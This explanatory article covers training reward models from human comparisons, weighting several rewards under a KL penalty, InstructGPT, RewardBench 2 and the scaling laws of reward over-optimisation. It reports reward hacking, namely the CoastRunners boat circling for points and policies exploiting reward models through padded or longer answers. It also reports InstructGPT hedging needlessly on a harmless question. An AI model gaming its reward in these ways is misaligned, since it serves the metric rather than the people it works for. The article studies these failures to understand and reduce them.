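# Reward models trained on human preferences, and the problem of optimising several rewards together

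## What a reward is, and what it means to optimise several at once

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. To train it, people compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and the network is adjusted until the answers they picked tend to score higher. Developers then use the number as the reward in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the idea became widely known through ChatGPT.

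Developers rarely train a model on only one reward. A company may want answers that are helpful, harmless, short and in the right format, and it may have a separate reward for each. Training needs a single number, so someone has to combine the rewards, usually by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. The weights determine how much each quality counts relative to the others, such as helpfulness against brevity. Less obviously, they also affect how hard training pushes the model overall.

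### One prompt, three answers

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a language model can give only three answers:

- A gives the times for a soft and a hard yolk in one sentence.
- B gives the same times and adds that a large egg, or one straight from the fridge, needs a minute more.
- C praises the question and spreads the content of A over four paragraphs.

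The model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning will change these probabilities, so developers first save a copy of the model, called the reference policy.

Now a reward model scores the answers 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Most readers would put B first and rate A and C about equally. Perhaps the people who made the comparisons were biased towards long, friendly answers, and the network learned that bias. Its score is a proxy reward, meaning that training raises it as a stand-in for what people want. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

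Even when a reward is written by hand rather than learned, an agent can score highly without doing what the designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's own score, which gave points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A reward model adds another source of error, because its scoring rule is itself an estimate from a limited number of human choices.

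Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. This is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that always gave answer C, which has a reference probability of 0.1, would have a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats.

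### Two ways to optimise a score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that developers typically raise a reward model's score by either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. This changes the distribution of answers without changing the network. With n = 4, the method returns answer C if at least one of the four draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. It returns A only if all four draws are A (0.06), and B otherwise (0.59).

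Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is an upper bound. The true figure for the egg prompt is 0.53 nats. The gap widens as n grows, because the true divergence approaches 2.3 nats, the value for always picking C, while the formula increases without limit. The formula is close for long answers, where the same text rarely appears twice among the n draws.

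Reinforcement learning changes the network itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above a baseline more likely. An answer's advantage is its score minus the baseline. The two algorithms that matter most for language models differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, usually uses a second network to estimate it. PPO also clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, so that training gains nothing by moving the policy far in a single update.

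GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops the second network and samples a group of answers to the same prompt, whose average score serves as the baseline. If the group for the egg prompt is A, A, B and C, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2 and the average is 0.75. Each A then falls 0.75 short, B stands 0.25 above the average and C stands 1.25 above it, so the update favours C most. (GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group, which matters a good deal once there are several rewards.)

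### The penalty for drifting, and the policy it leads to

Suppose training did nothing except maximise the average reward. The best policy would then give answer C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that a flawless reward would not prevent it: all the probability would still go to the single top answer, and the model would lose its variety. The usual remedy is to charge for drift. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy and r(y) for the reward of answer y, training maximises

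average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is a positive number that the developer picks. A large β makes drift expensive. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages collapse, and it keeps the policy's answers near the kind that the reward model saw in training, where its scores have some claim to be right.

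This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets it out with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

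optimal π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and renormalise. The source of the reward makes no difference. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the same formula covers learned preference scores and rewards from a rule that checks correctness.

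For the egg prompt with β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1, 0.4 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 2.33, gives A a probability of 0.21, B 0.47 and C 0.32. Only differences between scores matter, because adding five points to every score would multiply each product and Z by the same factor, which cancels. β determines how much those differences matter. If one answer scores β more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by e, about 2.72.

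The formula describes the optimum that training moves towards, and real runs may stop before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a test with a known reward. They found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, and further training closed most of it. Some developers leave out the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical problems with a rule-based reward. The formula then doesn't apply, because there is no β, and the amount of drift depends on things like the step size and when the developer stops training.

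### Several rewards in one formula

Now put a weighted sum in place of the single reward: R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y), and so on for as many rewards as there are. The optimum becomes

optimal π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((w₁/β) r₁(y) + (w₂/β) r₂(y)) / Z

The policy depends on the weights and β only through the ratios w₁/β and w₂/β. Doubling both weights gives the same policy as halving β, because either change doubles both ratios. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes in passing that β "can be absorbed into" the reward. A developer who sets two weights and β therefore makes only two independent choices. The ratio w₁ : w₂ sets the balance between the aims, and (w₁ + w₂)/β, which one can call the total pressure, sets how strongly the combined reward pulls the policy away from the reference.

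A weighted sum of rewards only makes sense if the rewards share a scale. If one reward model's scores spread over twice the range of another's, it has twice the influence on the sum at the same weight. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale of their single reward by normalising it to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers.

Suppose the developer of the egg model adds a second reward, for a warm tone, which gives C one point and A and B none. A third possible reward, for brevity, gives A two points, B one and C none. The table shows the optimal policy under various weights, with β = 1 throughout. "Helpfulness" refers to the original reward model.

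| Rewards and weights | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Helpfulness 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Helpfulness 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness 1, tone 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness 2, tone 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.88 |
| Helpfulness ½, tone ½ | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness 1, brevity 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

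A developer might add tone at full weight only to make the model a little friendlier, but if the helpfulness weight stays the same, this also doubles the total optimisation pressure. The drift rises from 0.26 to 0.70 nats, and C, the padded answer, becomes the most likely of the three.

One precaution is to rescale the weights so that they still add up to one. This keeps the total pressure at its old level but halves the weight on helpfulness. The effect is clearest in the odds of B against A, because these two answers differ in helpfulness but have the same tone score. The reference policy puts those odds at 0.8 to 1. Optimising for helpfulness alone raises them to 2.17, but after rescaling they drop to 1.32, even though the reward model has not changed. Halving β would restore the effect of helpfulness, but that is the same as going back to weights of one and one. Adding a second reward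 to a weighted sum therefore either raises the total pressure or lowers w₁/β.

The brevity scores are exactly opposite to the helpfulness scores, so with equal weights the two rewards cancel and the policy does not change, even though the total pressure has doubled. KL divergence measures the net effect of all the rewards, so a small value can result from weak pressure or from strong rewards that oppose each other.

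Some developers fix the drift instead of β. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2 percent at a time until the policy settled near a target, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another. With a fixed target, doubling every reward's weight has no effect, because β doubles too. An extra reward has to share the same permitted drift with the existing ones. To keep the egg model at 0.26 nats after adding tone at full weight, β must rise from 1 to about 1.57, which reduces the effective weight of helpfulness to about 64 percent of what it was.

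### Goodhart's law

If the rewards were accurate, stronger optimisation would produce better answers, though less varied ones. But a proxy reward may track quality well only among the answers that a model normally gives, and optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, including those that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues describe this problem by quoting Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

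*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. This is a stricter condition than the proxy exaggerating the gains, which can happen while quality is still rising. The egg prompt passes through both stages. If B is the best answer and A and C are equally middling, the policy's quality depends only on how often it gives B. With helpfulness at weight 1, B's share rises from 0.40 to 0.47, but the proxy reward overstates the improvement because C's share rises too. At weight 2, the proxy reward is higher still, but B's share has dropped to 0.33, below where it started.

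Adding tone at weight 1 does similar damage, with B at 0.30, even though the helpfulness weight is unchanged. Someone who had tested helpfulness alone at weight 1 and found it safe would have no reason to suspect that setting. The two rewards happen to overrate the same answer, and a weighted sum adds their errors together.

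## Building a reward model from human comparisons: InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3, its large 2020 model, to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human comparisons and built a reward model from them. Developers still use the same basic method. Christiano and colleagues had used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in 2017, and Stiennon and colleagues had used them to train models to summarise text in 2020. InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to almost anything customers might ask for.

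Training had three stages. First, labellers wrote example answers, and OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model was the reference policy. Labellers then compared answers from that model, and OpenAI trained the reward model on their choices. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scored higher.

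### From prompts to rankings

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface. The researchers removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from each user. They split the data by user so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, and labellers wrote the rest.

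For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. The labellers were about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Because of the cost, only one labeller judged most comparisons.

OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. InstructGPT used one reward model for all three rather than a weighted sum of separate rewards, so the labelling instructions determined which aim took priority. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a different balance from the one OpenAI used to judge the finished policy. OpenAI could not correct this afterwards by adjusting weights, because the balance was already built into the rankings.

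A phrase in the labellers' instructions can also have unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers highly.

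### From rankings to scores

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties.

The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. In an ordinary language model, the last layer takes the network's final hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers replaced this layer with one that multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights and outputs a single number. They decided against a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training could be unstable and PPO would have needed much more compute. They used the same 6-billion-parameter model to compute the reward for policies of every size, and Gao and colleagues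 later used it as the gold standard in their experiments.

A labeller's choice between two answers doesn't say what number either one should get. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(labeller prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

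where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 2 means that the model predicts an 88 percent chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 0.5 means 62 percent. Equivalently, the gap is the logarithm of the odds.

For the egg prompt, the reward model gave 0 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that labellers should choose B over A 73 percent of the time, C over B 73 percent, and C over A 88 percent. The last figure follows from the other two because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assumes that people's choices are consistent in this way, which may not be true of real labellers.

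For each pair, training minimises the loss

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The table gives the loss for several gaps. The last column is the size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly one training step pushes the gap wider.

| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Slope |
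|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair has the most influence on training when the model gets it badly wrong, and very little once the model gets it right by a wide margin. The slope of the loss never reaches zero, though, so widening the gap further always lowers the loss slightly.

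Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data, and it overfitted. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The network then had to evaluate each answer only once, which took much less computation, and its accuracy on new data improved considerably.

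### How well the scores predicted people's choices

Labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group, who produced none of the data and did not take the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

To test whether the reward model reflected only the tastes of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out. They therefore worked quite well for unfamiliar labellers, although these came from the same small workforce, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia.

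An accuracy of 72 percent is hard to judge without knowing the highest accuracy possible, which the labellers' agreement rate doesn't determine. If labellers split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree about 73 percent of the time, and a predictor that always chose the majority's preference would be right 84 percent of the time. If instead 45 percent of pairs had an obvious winner and labellers chose at random on the rest, agreement would again be about 73 percent, but no predictor could be right more often than that. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it. Several independent judgments of each pair would have distinguished these cases, but most pairs had only one.

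### What the loss leaves undetermined

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so it leaves one constant per prompt undetermined. For example, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every answer to another would not change the loss. Before starting PPO, OpenAI shifted all the scores by the same amount so that example answers written by the labellers averaged zero, but a single shift cannot set a separate constant for each prompt.

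This is harmless for many purposes, because best-of-n sampling, GRPO and the formula for the optimal policy all depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt. It matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every answer below some fixed score, because a score of 1 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

Multiplying all the scores by two is different, because it changes the gaps and so the predicted probabilities. The best scale therefore depends on how consistently the labellers in the data agree. If labellers prefer one answer to another with probability p, the average loss is smallest when σ(gap) = p, so the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.20 when 90 percent of labellers prefer the same answer and 0.62 when 65 percent do.

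Now suppose a developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for politeness, and adds their scores with equal weights. Among labellers, 65 percent find answer D more helpful than answer E, and 90 percent find E more polite. E's total score is therefore higher by 2.20 − 0.62 = 1.58. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of E against D by about 4.8, even though the developer gave the two aims the same weight.

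Labellers sometimes agree more because the difference between two answers is larger, but they also agree more when the difference is easy to see, which has little to do with its importance. Any labeller can tell whether an answer is polite, while few can check a drug dose. A wrong dose might therefore lower an answer's reward by half a point and a curt tone by two points. Even if each labeller is perfectly consistent, differences in their values make the pooled labels look noisy and shrink the gaps between rewards. Two reward models therefore share no common unit, and weighting them equally gives more influence to whichever aim has the less noisy labels.

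The developer could divide each reward by its standard deviation, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their single reward. This makes the spreads equal, but somebody still has to decide whether one standard deviation of helpfulness is worth one standard deviation of politeness.

The spread of the scores can also depend on when training stops. If every label for a certain kind of pair points the same way, then p = 1 and the formula for the best gap has no finite value, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When each pair has only one label, as in most of InstructGPT's data, a network that memorises individual pairs can keep widening the gap for all of them. In OpenAI's experiments, going through the data more than once quickly made the reward model worse on new comparisons.

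Whether a score gap can be read as a probability therefore has to be tested. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to convert reward models' scores for four candidate answers into the probability that each is the best. It measures the calibration error, which is the typical difference between the stated probability and how often the model is right. Accurate reward models tended to be well calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model can rank answers well even when its score gaps imply too much or too little confidence.

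### InstructGPT's own joint objective

InstructGPT had only one reward model, but the objective for its policy had three terms. Besides the reward and the penalty for drift, OpenAI added a term for ordinary text. Training maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

where x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer and z is a passage from the data on which GPT-3 had originally trained. A policy scores well on the third term if it can still predict such passages. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

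The researchers added the term because training on the reward alone had lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense), and a set of French-to-English translations. They call this decline an alignment tax, and they worried that it would give developers a reason to prefer models that were more capable but less aligned.

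The researchers tried a heavier penalty for drift (a larger β), but the reward fell significantly and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty measures drift only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. The third term directly measures what happens on other kinds of text, and for some value of γ, both test scores recovered with very little loss of reward.

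With the chosen settings, the third term reduced the drops in performance on all the public tests, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It remained behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the policies with and without the extra term about equally. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, 85 percent of the time. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3 model.

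The coefficients 0.02 and 27.8 multiply quantities that have different scales and come from different texts, so their ratio of over a thousand doesn't measure how much more OpenAI cared about old text than about drift. For the same reason, the researchers had to find a workable γ by trying values and looking at the results.

The length of the training run, 256,000 sampled answers, presumably limited the policy's drift more than β did, because InstructGPT's answers were far more varied than β = 0.02 alone would produce. If γ were 0, the formula for the optimal policy would apply, and a score gap of 0.5 would multiply the odds between two answers by exp(0.5/0.02), or about 72 billion. The policy would then almost always choose the higher-scoring answer of the two, even though the reward model predicts that only 62 percent of labellers would prefer it.

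### How developers train and test open reward models

The details of the recipe have changed since 2022. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of reward models under controlled conditions to find out which details matter. They started from openly available models already trained to follow instructions, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and used the Bradley–Terry loss on two public preference datasets.

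The choice of starting model mattered a lot. On mathematics, a reward model made from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat reward models ten times larger made from Llama. Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics. Of the two data collections, the one from the company Skywork helped most with safety and with keeping to the topic, while the one from the Tulu project at the Allen Institute for AI helped with factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average for every starting model. Malik and colleagues also found that a second pass through the data can help, contrary to OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT. Eight of their eighteen best models had gone through the data twice.

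RewardBench 2 is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and gets a point if that answer scores highest. Guessing would earn 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts are requests from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

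A sixth category, called Ties, tests the spread of the scores. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring right answers. A model that scored "red" three points above "green" would fail unless its gap between right and wrong answers was more than three points. In training, scoring red above green would make the policy favour red, even though both answers are correct.

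Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench of 2024. The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1 percent but scored only 66.3 percent on precise instructions.

Some of the entries are ordinary language models that have no scoring head and instead read the answers and write a verdict. Developers call them generative reward models, particularly when they have been trained to give reasons before deciding. Developers can also give such a model a rubric, an explicit list of criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model in mid-2025, averaged 79.5 percent. It scored much higher than the Skywork model in mathematics, with 89.8 percent against 77.6, but much lower on keeping to the topic.

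### Whether a benchmark score predicts the result of training

Developers who use a benchmark to pick a reward model want a better policy. RewardBench 2 is a good guide to which reward models work well for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This makes sense because the benchmark and best-of-n sampling involve nearly the same task of finding the best answer in a small set. *PRMB* (2026) reports weaker correlations for counselling conversations, 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for a benchmark built for that field.

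*RewardBench 2* includes reinforcement learning runs, using PPO, with 17 reward models. All the runs started from the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before training. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but beyond a modest threshold, a better benchmark score made little difference. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 all brought the policy's average to about 60.

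Some of the best reward models on the benchmark did worse than this. They came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu, and the policy improved little or not at all, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's family, instead of downloading the finished model.

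The problem is older than this benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of its time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) shows one way this can happen. It compared policies trained with reward models of various sizes and found RewardBench useful but not always predictive. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a general test that corrects for style and about 3 percent better on competition mathematics. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more than the benchmark score. A test made of fixed answers can easily miss this weakness, because those answers don't come from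 a policy trained against the reward model.

Another defect of simple accuracy, analysed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. In reinforcement learning, some errors are harmless and a few even help. For example, if a reward model misranks two answers that the policy almost never gives, training is hardly affected. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm each error does. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than simple accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

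With generative reward models, one can also check the reasons they give. *R-Align* (2026) compares two scores, one for how often the judge picks the right answer and one that also takes account of whether its rationale holds up. On the preference dataset HelpSteer3, the plain score had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of training, and the score that included the rationale had a correlation of 0.95. The contrast probably exaggerates the weakness of plain accuracy, because all the judges got between 73 and 76 percent of the answers right, which left little variation to correlate with the results. Still, the finding fits the idea that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as length, and that a policy will then learn to exploit that reason.

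Benchmarks for individual users' tastes are less developed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks. All its rank correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it ranked six items. If it compared only six reward models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

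### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero remedy

A reward model that does well on familiar answers may fail on answers from a policy it was not trained on. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of new prompts and new answering models separately. They trained reward models on answers from 17 language models and measured agreement with another reward model, ArmoRM, which they treated as the ground truth. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached 0.705 on new prompts with answers from the familiar models, but only 0.587 on new prompts with answers from four new models.

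Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the hidden states. A reward model's score is the hidden state multiplied by the weights of the scoring head, which one can write as

score = (length of the weight vector) × (length of the hidden state) × (cosine of the angle between them)

The weight vector's norm (its length) starts at about 1 and stays there throughout training. But the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers widens, and the network widens this gap largely by pushing the answers' hidden states further apart. The norms of the hidden states then vary widely, and their range shifts on unfamiliar answers. An answer could therefore get an extreme score because its hidden state has a large norm, regardless of the answer's quality.

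They tested this explanation by changing the loss. A version that pushed the gaps even wider did worse than the ordinary loss on all four test sets, while one that stopped widening gaps once they were large enough sometimes did better. But removing the effect of magnitude altogether, by dividing the scores by their own size, gave worse results on every test set, so the norms must carry some useful information.

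Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score of all answers in the batch)²

where a batch is the set of pairs that the network processes in one training step and λ is a small positive number. The penalty has an interesting relation to the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. Write the two scores in a pair as m + d/2 and m − d/2. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap d, and the penalty depends only on the midpoints m. It therefore pulls the scores for different prompts towards a common centre, which the ordinary loss doesn't do at all.

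The formula doesn't directly limit the gaps between scores. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as acting against individual scores of large magnitude, but as written it responds to such a score only to the extent that the score moves the batch average. They did measure a much narrower spread of norms after training with the penalty, though the formula alone does not guarantee this.

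The regularised reward models agreed best with ArmoRM on all four test sets, and their advantage grew with model size. Hong and colleagues then trained a small policy with a plain reward model and again with a regularised one. In both runs, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising. ArmoRM's score rose steadily in the regularised run but stopped improving halfway through the plain one.

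They also tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork's data and tested it on RM-Bench, another benchmark of answer pairs. With λ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 55.7 percent on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, but fell from 88.4 to 81.9 percent on the easy pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1 to 70.0 percent, and did not reflect the differences they report in reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models. There, regularisation cut the length of the policy's answers by 40 percent and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, by 7 percent.

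## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

To find when further optimisation starts making a policy's answers worse, researchers have to judge its answers at many stages, with enough judgments at each stage to detect small differences. Paying people to do this is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They found simple formulas for how quality rises and then falls, and later researchers have often copied their experiment's design.

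### The experiment

The stand-in was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and its score is the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10,000 pairs for testing and used the other 90,000 to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The training labels recorded only which answer in each pair was preferred, not the gold scores.

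They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold model scored the resulting answers but did not influence the optimisation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture in full, and a small network that imitates a much larger one has a similar limitation.

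One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. As the number of answers grows, the proxy score of the best one can only rise, but its gold score can rise or fall, so a clear pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

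### Two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for drift. In both formulas, α determines the initial gains and β determines how quickly they turn into losses.

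The square root is a natural choice. Suppose that a reward model's scores for the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting the whole distribution up by m raises the average score by m with the smallest possible divergence from the reference policy, m²/2 nats. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and a perfect reward model would give a straight line in d.

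Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen those data when they chose it.

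The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse. The proxy rewards were harder to model than the gold rewards. They grew roughly in proportion to d, but no formula fitted them satisfactorily.

### Where the peaks lie

The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

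d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
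| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

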